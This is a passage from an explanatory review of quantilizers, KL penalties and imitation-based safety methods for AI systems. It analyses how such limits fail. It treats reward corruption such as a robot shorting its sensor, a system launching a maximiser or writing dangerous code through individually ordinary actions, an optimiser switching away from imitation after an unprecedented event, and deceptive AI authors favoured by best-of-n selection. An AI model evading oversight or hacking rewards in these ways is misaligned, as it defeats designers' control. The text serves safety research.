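Their other main result concerns limited optimisation, where they maximise the score with a KL penalty and take the best policies available to an uninformed agent as the base. However few bits the designers can communicate, some score and some strength of optimisation will do better on average than not optimising at all, provided that some of the base policies may turn out better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' law". The covariance rule from the start of this section suggests why it holds. If a score correlates positively with true value among the base policies, true value rises at first as optimisation increases, so a small enough step must help. The law does not guarantee that the gain is large or that a score the designers already have will produce it, and it does not specify how strong the optimisation should be.

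## Long sequences of actions and agents that build other agents

The quantilizer theorem limits the expected harm from one choice to 1/q times the human average. A system that makes many choices in a row can exceed that limit even if it quantilizes each one, because the density ratios multiply. Quantilizing whole plans restores the limit but reduces performance and needs far more computation. A system that can build other agents poses a related problem, since those agents need not be quantilizers.

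### How density ratios multiply

Suppose the sales assistant makes 20 decisions in a day about how to pursue one reluctant customer, and pushier messages score higher. With q = 0.5 at each step, it always picks from the pushier half of what salespeople would do at that point. The density ratio of the whole day is the product of the ratios at each step, so for T steps

s(a₁, …, a_T) / p(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ (1/q)^T

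For 20 steps this is 2²⁰, or about a million. At any given step, half of all salespeople would choose something this pushy, so a supervisor who checked the messages one at a time would see nothing unusual. But if their choices are independent, only about one day in a million would be this pushy throughout, and the customer might well call such a day harassment.

### Quantilizing whole plans

The alternative is to treat the whole day as one choice and quantilize over complete plans. The density ratio of any plan is then at most 1/q, however many steps it has. Because the customer may reply, a plan has to be a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every possible situation.

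The table compares the two approaches for 20 independent steps whose scores are normally distributed and add up.

| Method | Average gain per step (standard deviations) | Limit on the density ratio of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, q = 0.5 | 0.80 | 1,000,000 |
| Whole plan, q = 0.5 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Whole plan, q = 1/2,100 | 0.80 | 2,100 |

With the same q, the plan-level quantilizer gains much less, because it requires only that the day as a whole be above average. It needs a much smaller q to match the step-level quantilizer's gain, but even then its limit on harm is about 500 times lower. The step-level quantilizer makes an above-average choice every time, which is a very unusual way to get a high total.

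The drawback is the amount of searching required. Only one human plan in 2,100 passes the cut, so the system would have to sample about 42,000 steps to find one, compared with about 40 if it quantilized each step separately. It would also have to predict how each plan would turn out before starting.

Gillen suggests building the plan one piece at a time. The system can draw the first action from the plan-level quantilizer's distribution, then the second given the first, and so on. The probability of the first action is

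s(a₁) = p(a₁) × P(the plan ends above the cut | a₁) / q

Taylor's example of two games shows how this works. In each game the system names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, while people name numbers at random. Quantilizing the pair at q = 1/8 keeps the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. If the first number is 0.9, the second can be anything from 0.6 to 1. The first draw then has a density ratio of 0.4/0.125 = 3.2 and the second has 1/0.4 = 2.5, which multiply to 8. Quantilizing each game separately at 1/8 would require both numbers to be above 0.875, and such pairs would be 64 times as likely as among people.

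This method gives the right distribution without sampling whole plans, provided that the system has the correct probability that each action will lead to a plan above the cut. Estimating that probability is much of the difficulty of planning, and errors in the estimates can multiply over the steps, as the ratios do.

### Total and per-step KL budgets

Density ratios multiply over a sequence of actions, so the KL divergence of the whole sequence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations the system gets into. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per step, which adds up to about 13.9 nats over 20 steps.

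A per-step budget keeps the system close to human behaviour at each step, but the total divergence it allows grows with the length of the run. If people cause some accident once in a million steps, a budget of 0.01 nats per step allows the system to cause it with a probability of up to 0.16% at each step. Over 1,000 steps, people would cause the accident in 0.1% of runs and the system in up to 79%.

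A total budget limits how unusual the whole run can be, but the system may spend all of it at one moment, much as the simulated teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment spent most of its budget on switching to silence. It also becomes more restrictive as runs get longer. If the score is a sum of T independent, normally distributed steps with standard deviation σ, a total budget of B nats allows an average gain per step of at most

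σ × √(2B/T)

With a total budget of 2 nats, the system can gain two standard deviations on a single step but only 0.2 per step over 100 steps. If it were allowed 2 nats on every step, it could gain two standard deviations each time, but its total divergence over 100 steps would reach 200 nats. A system that runs indefinitely under a fixed total budget therefore has to become almost an imitator. Under a fixed per-step budget, total divergence can keep growing until there is eventually no useful limit on rare events.

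### Harm that adds up step by step

Quantilizing each step separately is much safer if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the others. Taylor shows that in a series of independent games, where the total hidden harm is the sum of the harm in each game, the limit on expected harm is still 1/q times the human average. If 20 decisions by people do an average of 20 points of harm in total, the expected harm from the system with q = 0.5 is at most 40.

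Taylor also gives an extreme example of how this assumption can fail. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and people would do either with equal probability. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. The trading program could then write the code for a dangerous AI through its trades, without ever being more than twice as likely as people to make a given trade. Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently would not produce this outcome. The example shows only that limiting the ratio at each step cannot rule it out.

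Many cases lie in between. If the games are independent and each source of harm depends on at most m of them, harm is at most (1/q)^m times the human average, because only the density ratios for those m games matter. At q = 0.5, for example, harm that takes three decisions to produce is at most eight times the human average, even over thousands of steps.

Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control* extends the idea to environments in which earlier actions affect later situations. The environment is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next situation, or state, depends only on the current state and action. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty that is never negative. The designers know only that the average penalty under a reference policy, such as human behaviour, is at most some amount η. The system chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, which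 means maximising

average reward − η × max over s of [Z(s)/Z₀(s)]

Z(s) is the share of time the system spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and Z₀(s) is the share under the reference policy. The second term is the worst penalty consistent with what the designers know, since all the harm could be in the state that the system visits most often relative to how often people visit it.

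This approach can limit the harassment that the step-by-step quantilizer misses. Suppose one state is "this customer has already had ten pushy messages today", and salespeople are in that state 0.1% of the time. If the chosen policy has a maximum ratio of 5, the system can be in that state at most 0.5% of the time, however ordinary each message was.

Kosoy proved that with a constant discount rate, the best policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose at random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the method assumes a known environment with a finite number of states, and it protects only against harm that the states record. To cover the trading example, each state would have to include the whole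 history of trades, so there would be 2 to the power of a million states.

### Agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* applies quantilizing to agents that learn from a reward signal that is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If the reward could be wrong in any state and in any way, no agent can do well, because the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

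Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most n of the N states are corrupt. In their simplest case, the agent can reach any state and stay there. True rewards range from 0 to 1, and high rewards are common: for any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. The agent works as follows:

1. It explores until it has visited every state.
2. It lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ.
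3. It picks one of them at random, goes there and stays.

At least (1 − δ)N states qualify, and at worst n of them are corrupt and give no true reward, so the agent's average true reward is at least δ × (1 − n/((1 − δ)N)). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(n/N), which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √(n/N))². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with an agent that knows the true reward. Under the same conditions, a maximiser or an agent that tries to infer the true reward from the observed one can lose almost all of the reward.

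This version does not involve human behaviour. The agent chooses uniformly among states, so the guarantee depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. It also matters whether the agent randomises over states or actions. Suppose many actions lead to a corrupt state and only one to a good state with almost the same reward. An agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomises over the two states ends up there half the time.

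The same difficulty affects whole plans. If many routes lead to a single corrupt state, the best-scoring policies may all get their reward there, and choosing among them at random does not help. Everitt and colleagues address this by selecting policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, and giving more weight to policies rewarded in more states. The resulting guarantee is often weak, because an agent that has to keep moving spends little time in any rewarding state. The method is also impractical because it requires an estimate of every policy's value. A human base distribution would help if people seldom visit the corrupt state, because the routes to it would then have a low total probability.

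They tested the simple idea in a small grid world. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and every other tile was worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and the softmax version chooses more randomly.

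| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilising agents did much better than the others when there were several goal tiles. Their results also varied widely between runs, as expected of agents that pick a tile at random and stay there. With one goal tile, all three thresholds should select the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, for an average of 0.45. But the agent with δ = 0.8 got only 0.05, less than it would have got by standing on an empty tile. The experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't test the theorem's bound, because the theorem doesn't apply to a grid with so few high-reward tiles.

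Everitt and colleagues expect the method to work well in OpenAI's boat-racing game. An agent that accepted a score about 20% lower than it would get by circling in the lagoon could choose among many winning strategies.

### Many runs and identical copies

A limit on the harm per task doesn't limit the total. Suppose people cause a serious accident once in a million tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause one in 100,000. If it does ten million tasks a day, that is up to 100 accidents a day, where people doing the same work would cause 10. For N tasks, a human accident rate of r and at most A acceptable accidents, the designers need

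q ≥ N × r / A

If only five accidents a day are acceptable, q would have to be at least 2, which is impossible, so even an exact imitator would be too dangerous. Whether this standard is fair depends on what the system replaces. If people were already doing those ten million tasks, an imitator adds no harm, but cheap AI labour may greatly increase the number of tasks done, and with it the number of accidents.

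Correlation between copies doesn't change the average number of accidents, but it can change how much damage they do. If each of 1,000 copies has a one in 100,000 chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, one of them fails about every 100 days. If they always fail together, all 1,000 fail about once every 270 years. A market, for example, can absorb one bad trade more easily than 1,000 at once. If damage grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, the correlated copies do about 1,000 times as much damage on average as the independent ones.

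Copies acting at the same time raise the same mathematical problem as steps in a sequence. Suppose ten human traders each have a 1% chance of selling everything at a given moment. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell is 10⁻²⁰. Ten quantilizers with q = 0.1 that choose independently could raise it to 10⁻¹⁰, and ten that share a single random draw could raise it to 10%. In both cases each copy has at most a 10% chance of selling, so tests of a single copy would not reveal the difference.

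Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent that runs the same code as another, with the same experiences, should reason as though it controlled both. For safety, designers should probably assume that it does control both. The relevant base probability is then the chance that a whole group of people would act the same way at once, which is usually far lower than the chance that one person would. Giving each copy its own random draws helps, but the copies still share any error in the score or in their model of people.

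### Whether a quantilizer would build another quantilizer

Demski and Garrabrant object that quantilizing is unlikely to "tile", meaning that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or to build new agents that quantilize. A plan to write and launch a maximiser may score very well. Suppose one in 1,000 human plans does this, and these plans score highest. A quantilizer then launches a maximiser 1% of the time with q = 0.1, 10% of the time with q = 0.01, and every time with q = 0.001.

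The theorem still holds in this case, because any harm the maximiser does is part of the hidden cost of the plan that launched it. But the designers may have estimated the average cost of human plans from a period when people rarely launched such programs, or when the programs were too weak to do much damage. Their estimate would then be far too low. A system that quantilizes step by step could also get around the limit by writing a dangerous program out of individually ordinary lines of code.

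An early reply, in MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, is that a quantilizer will avoid handing its task to a maximiser if it would be bizarre for people to do so. This was more reassuring in 2015, before programmers routinely delegated work to AI agents. Gillen accepts that quantilizers do not always avoid such handovers, and suggests penalising plans that would give the system much more power than expected.

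Alex Appel offers a more fundamental reply in a 2023 forum post, *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, with the proofs in a companion post, *Infrafunctions Proofs*. The main post starts from the usual argument that an agent that chooses at random will not keep doing so. If an agent has a single utility function, a random mixture of actions can be optimal only if every action in it is optimal. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions could therefore improve its results by rewriting itself to stop taking them.

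Appel's agent has a set of possible utility functions instead of one, containing every function whose average difference from the visible score, under the base distribution, is below some limit. The agent judges each policy by the function in the set that gives it the lowest value. This is the same worst case as in Taylor's argument, where an adversary chooses the errors, so the agent quantilizes because that is best by its own standards. If the designers limit the root-mean-square difference instead of the average, the best policy raises each density ratio in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, much as the chi-squared penalty does.

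The post also proves that the agent can update its set of functions after any series of observations so that, judged from the start, no other goal would have served it better. It therefore has no incentive to replace its goal with an ordinary utility function. However, the update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. Suppose one function in the set mostly rewards protecting customers' privacy, and the agent would have protected privacy very well if a certain customer had replied. If the customer doesn't reply, the agent may give that customer's privacy little weight. This is consistent with the original plan, because that function already scores well on average.

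A commenter on the post objects that its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about average error. If the score is that accurate under the base distribution, an ordinary quantilizer is stable too, because any plan that builds a harmful agent must be very rare among people. It is hard to make sure that the assumption is true. Simple base distributions don't clearly separate plans that build optimisers from plans that don't, so plans that build optimisers can make up most of the top fraction. Testing the score on these plans would mean carrying some of them out.

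The same commenter proposes that the designers draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and have the agent assume the worst beyond them. A set of utility functions is a convenient way to represent these boundaries, which would apply to the agent's own actions and to those of any agent it built. But the agent would then have a reason to stop people from taking the world into unfamiliar situations, even when they wanted to.

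## When the model of human behaviour is learned from data

The guarantees described so far hold relative to the base distribution. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human actions, so developers use a model trained on records of what people did as the base distribution. A system can stay close to such a model and still act as no human would, because the model gives small probabilities to actions people never take, and an optimiser can select those actions. A remedy exists in theory, but there is no practical version for language models.

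### Close to the model but far from people

Let p, m and s be the probability distributions over actions for people, the learned model and the system, respectively. Designers want KL(s‖p) to be small. They can limit KL(s‖m), and training the model makes KL(p‖m) small, but these do not guarantee a small KL(s‖p) because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

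Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example that also works for the sales assistant. Suppose no salesperson ever forges a signature, the model gives forgery a probability of one in 1,000, and the system copies the model exactly. KL(s‖m) is then zero and KL(p‖m) is 0.001 nats, but KL(s‖p) is infinite.

The gap between the two distances follows from the definition:

KL(s‖p) = KL(s‖m) + E_s[ln(m/p)]

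The last term averages the model's overestimates over the system's actions, so it grows if the system often takes actions whose probability the model overestimates. Suppose people forge a signature in one of every million decisions, the model still estimates one in 1,000, and the system forges one in 10% of its decisions. The developer measures a divergence of 0.37 nats from the model, while the true divergence from people is 1.06 nats.

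Standard training raises the probability that the model gives to recorded human actions, which lowers KL(p‖m). This requires only the records and the model's probabilities. Measuring KL(s‖p) would require people's probabilities for whatever the system does, including things nobody has done. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) likewise notes that demonstrations are enough to calculate the divergence from expert to learner, but not from learner to expert. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses the direction from learner to teacher. That direction is easier to work with when the teacher is another model, because a program can read the teacher's probabilities directly.

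Low training error gives some protection. The total probability that the model puts on actions people never take is at most 1 − e^(−KL(p‖m)), which is 0.1% at 0.001 nats. That probability hardly matters if the system only imitates, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise it to 10%. The protection also weakens over long sequences because the errors add up. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2.56 nats over 256 tokens, at which point the model could produce something no human would write up to 92% of the time.

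### Why a careful imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues show that the problem persists even for an ideal learner, which they call a Bayesian imitator. It considers every program that could describe how the demonstrator acts. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator updates these weights using the records and predicts with the weighted average. This method is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a standard of careful, open-minded prediction.

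Suppose this imitator has learned from 10,000 days of sales records. One hypothesis is that the salesperson records only valid sales. Another is that the salesperson does so until the company first changes its currency, then records whatever gives the highest total. The second hypothesis is a longer program and starts with less weight, but both fit the records equally well, so the records cannot reduce its weight relative to the first.

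The paper's main theorem generalises this example. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any target score v below the best achievable, some policy scores higher than v, and its total KL divergence from the imitator, from then on, is at most

ln 2 × [K(E) + K(U) + K(vh) + d]

- K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event.
- K(U) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the score. If the score is just the sum of the rewards, this is very short.
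- K(vh) is the length of the shortest program that calculates v times h, where h is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The policy searches for a plan that scores above v and uses this number to know when to stop. Cohen and colleagues find this term harder to interpret, but v can be adjusted to make the product simple.
- d is a small constant for the code that does the searching and updating.

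(The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. Its proof supports the tighter limit given here, in nats.)

The proof has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator and add an instruction to switch to the high-scoring policy once E has happened. The extra length is the sum in brackets, which we can call Δ.
2. The altered hypothesis therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
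3. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on hypotheses that predict the switch. The density ratio of a system that does switch is at most 2^Δ, and its divergence is at most Δ × ln 2.

If Δ is 20 bits, for example, the switch uses at most 13.9 nats, however long the system then runs. Sampling from the imitator would be fairly safe, because it would make the switch about once in a million times. The danger comes from optimising against the imitator. With a budget of 7 nats, a KL-constrained system could make the same switch about 55% of the time, while a quantilizer with the same divergence could do so only 0.1% of the time.

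The system doesn't need to start in an unfamiliar situation. If its goal isn't urgent, it can imitate people until something unprecedented happens, using almost none of its KL budget, and then use the rest to switch away from imitation.

More data barely helps, because the amount of data does not appear in the theorem. Data matters only because it uses up simple events, so the events that are still unprecedented are more complex. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in someone's last month with the simplest new event in their second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. For instance, "it is now step one billion" takes few bits to describe but cannot happen before step one billion. However long the system has run, some later step number has a very short description.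 The largest KL budget that could prevent such a switch therefore hardly grows with data. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows only that high-scoring policies exist within a modest budget. Cohen and colleagues base the claim that these policies are harmful on separate arguments that near-maximal scores are often bad when the score is imperfect. The theorem also can't be used to set a safe budget, because nobody can calculate these program lengths in general.

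Choosing a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, such as total variation distance, does not solve the problem. The best policy under a limit on total variation makes only the highest-scoring actions more likely, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of human behaviour. If the policy made some lower-scoring action more likely than it is among people, moving a little of that probability to a top-scoring action would raise the average score without increasing the distance, so the policy would not be the best.

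### The experiment with a silent teacher

To see whether real networks show a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues ran the experiment introduced earlier, in which a language model plays a teacher. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, served as the teacher's base distribution and also wrote the student's replies. A separate program rated the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1 and gave empty replies 0.5. They trained three agents with a total budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

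The agents' drift towards silence, described earlier, increased their total reward because an exchange in which neither side speaks takes very few tokens, so many neutral rewards fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agents also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for more exchanges. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for this change, and they could not make the student's replies reliably empty.

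The researchers then trained agents on conversations of 512 tokens instead of 256, with the same total budget. Silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although one might expect a smaller budget per token to make the agent more human-like. Once an agent has used the part of its budget needed to switch to silence, a longer conversation only gives it more time to stay silent.

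GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

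More optimisation made the teacher worse and its behaviour simpler. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour was further from that of people than from that of the model. An agent that always does what the model does once in 22,000 conversations diverges from the model by about 10 nats. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". This is a judgement rather than a measurement. Mixtral may have learned from web pages where transcripts with blank turns are more common than such silences are in real teaching.

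The results support part of the theory. An optimiser found a simple behaviour that the base model had not ruled out, and adopting it incurred a mostly one-off penalty. Another part of the theory is that near-optimal policies tend to be simple because a short program can search for them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm this, because silence is simple whether or not it earns a high score. The experiment also did not involve waiting for an unprecedented event, and the outcome was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe.

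In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter compares the result to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly in ways that cause a classifier to make mistakes. The commenter suggests measuring divergence at several scales, for instance by checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal in addition to checking each token. A summary of the silent lesson would probably look odd, but a penalty on summaries would need its own model of normal summaries, and that model could have the same weakness.

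### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of base model, the pessimistic imitator developed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses. The pessimistic one gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks the human to choose with whatever probability remains. This example has three plausible hypotheses about a salesperson:

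| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record valid sales only | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Add a false sale | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Forge a signature | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask the human | – | – | – | 0.08 |

A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier hypotheses. If the true description of the human starts with weight w, it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For this bound to be 99% when w is one in a million, α has to be one in 100 million.

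As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. Replacing the imitator's probabilities with the human's can then only lower the divergence, so

KL(s‖p) ≤ KL(s‖pessimistic imitator)

Any system within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the real human. This solves the problems caused by the direction of the divergence and the missing triangle inequality. If the human would never do something, a system with finite divergence from the imitator will never do it either. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A KL budget still has the weaknesses described earlier, including weak protection against actions that humans take very rarely.

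The drawback is that disagreement between hypotheses uses up the budget. In the example, the imitator's probabilities for acting add up to only 0.92. A system that never asked for help would have a divergence of at least −ln 0.92, or 0.083 nats, per decision, and 8.3 nats over 100 such decisions. The system therefore has to be able to ask for help, or at least to do nothing.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it will ask less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the sum of θ³ over all time has an expected value of at most

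A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions. This allows an unlimited number of requests. With θ = 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes add up to about 2.6, although the imitator asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The limit is also far too loose to be of practical use. With three actions and the values of w and α above, it is about 7 × 10³¹, so the imitator could ask at every step for as long as anyone would run it.

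The imitator did much better in a toy example. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator considers 531,441 hypotheses about how the employee decides. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the employee for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the employee handled about 4% of the requests.

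Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also compare whole histories, since one mistake can lead to situations the human would never have reached. They assume that the true hypothesis stays among the plausible ones and that the environment reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The KL divergence from imitator to human then grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step goes to zero. They also show that events that are extremely unlikely when the human acts are unlikely when the imitator acts, although the bound on the imitator's probability falls only slowly as the human's probability falls.

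All these guarantees require the true human policy to be among the hypotheses, and its starting weight to be known well enough to choose α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the first condition is unrealistic in many settings, and they offer no general method for meeting the second. Cohen and colleagues add that nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Networks trained on the same data may all give some probability to the same bad behaviour.

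Even a perfect model of human behaviour would limit what the system can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible. A forum commenter objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argues that in unfamiliar cases people can judge results better than they can judge behaviour. Someone can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the same steps to reach it. In such cases, a rule based on what people might do would block useful actions along with harmful ones.

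### Attempts since 2024

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that works with existing models. It does not learn from a human or optimise a score. Instead, it combines k models, of which at least s are safe, without needing to know which ones:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
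3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is rejected, try again, up to R times in total, and then decline to answer.

The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance across the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. With s = 1, the rule uses the lowest probability for each output, much like the pessimistic imitator. A larger R makes refusals rarer but weakens the guarantee.

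In an image generation test, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none over 30 prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The unsafe source was also easy to exclude, because it gave a probability of one to its own picture and zero to every alternative.

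The main obstacle for language models is that even harmless ones can overlap very little. Kalai and colleagues note that this overlap may shrink exponentially with output length. The pessimistic imitator has a similar difficulty when it works token by token. If its hypotheses share 90% of their probability at each token, it has a 0.003% chance of completing 100 tokens without asking for help. Short, tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula, are more promising.

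*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar situations. The problem in Cohen and colleagues' theorem arises because an open-minded learner cannot rule out that a simple, unprecedented event will change everything. This agent uses the same fact to treat such events as a warning. Its real rewards are between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue in familiar situations but not necessarily in new ones. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over.

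Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the optimising part of the agent is never the first to cause a given simple event. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. It learns from its mentors by handing control to them at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent has not been made practical. It also cannot distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it may never reach a superhuman result that its mentors could not produce. And it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

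The theorem guarantees that the agent matches its mentors but not that it surpasses them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) offers only informal reasons to expect an earlier agent of this kind to do better than imitation. One is that a mostly pessimistic agent could still act on patterns it had identified with very high confidence, even if the mentor had not exploited them.

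Asking for help also depends on someone being available. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves, under standard assumptions, that an agent can approach the best possible performance while the share of steps in which it asks for help falls towards zero. But *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) points out that capable mentors can be expensive or impractical at scale, and studies agents that can decline to act but cannot ask for help. Such an agent can learn safely from situations close to familiar ones. If every situation is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to find out which actions are beneficial.

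### When the likeliest author is not human

A language model can also be dangerous as a base distribution when its predictions are accurate, because the author it predicts may not be human. In the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers a developer who prompts a model with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish a task, draws many continuations and keeps the best. A single draw would resemble the work of a random good person, but the best of very many might be the work of an unusually capable biologist, of the same biologist on the best day of their life, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

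Selecting continuations for quality changes their likely author. Suppose, for illustration, that the model attributes one continuation in 100,000 to an AI, and that an AI always reaches the required quality.

| Share of human continuations good enough | Chance that a selected continuation has an AI author |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

The quantilizer theorem still holds when the model is learned from data, but it limits expected harm to a multiple of the average harm under the model, not of the average harm people do. If the designers estimated harm from human records, their estimate leaves out the AI authors that strong selection favours. These authors are not necessarily harmful, but human behaviour is no evidence that they are safe.

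*Conditioning Predictive Models* reaches a similar conclusion about prompting. Getting more capable output from a model requires conditioning it on something less likely, which adds risk. The trade can still be worthwhile if the model assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. Jermyn is more pessimistic and doubts that quantilizing has much advantage over the underlying model, because it adds danger along with power. A commenter on Jermyn's post replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than unrestricted optimisers, not safer than the model they sample from, and thinks unsafe training data is a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off.

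The more AI-written text the training data include, the sooner the switch to AI authors happens. If one document in 100 of the relevant kind has an AI author, and the other assumptions stay the same, text that meets a standard one human in 100 can meet will have an AI author about half the time. The effect on safety depends on what those AI authors did. Ordinary chatbot answers may be harmless. But if the data include programs by agents that cheated on their tests, selecting for programs that pass tests will favour the same tricks, even if human programmers hardly ever use them.

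Some developers might add AI text deliberately. A commenter on Jermyn's post suggests feeding a model's own outputs back into its training, so that requests for fairly good research gradually produce better results and nobody has to ask for an extreme one. Jermyn replies that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden jump to a deceptive AI, but a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. The density ratios also multiply across rounds, as they do over a sequence of actions. If each round trains only on the better half of the previous round's output, each model would be close to the one before it, but some outputs can be about 1,000 times as likely after ten rounds as they were among people, and about a million times as likely after twenty.

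Training only on text from before AI writing was common would reduce the problem but leave out recent knowledge, and a model could still simulate AI authors based on fiction and forecasts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator avoids one form of contamination by recording who chose each action and learning only from the human's choices. Developers could keep similar records for new demonstrations, but such records would be hard to reconstruct for text already on the web.

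## How far above human performance such systems get

Staying close to human behaviour limits both how well a system can perform and how much harm it can do. A system that chooses among the best actions people might take can get results that few people achieve, but each further improvement takes far more computing and allows more harm. In games, driving and robot control, developers have often raised performance while keeping behaviour recognisably human, which also helps when people have to predict what the system will do. But few of these systems clearly outperform skilled people, and the experiments mostly measured how closely the systems resembled humans rather than any hidden harm.

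### What selection can achieve

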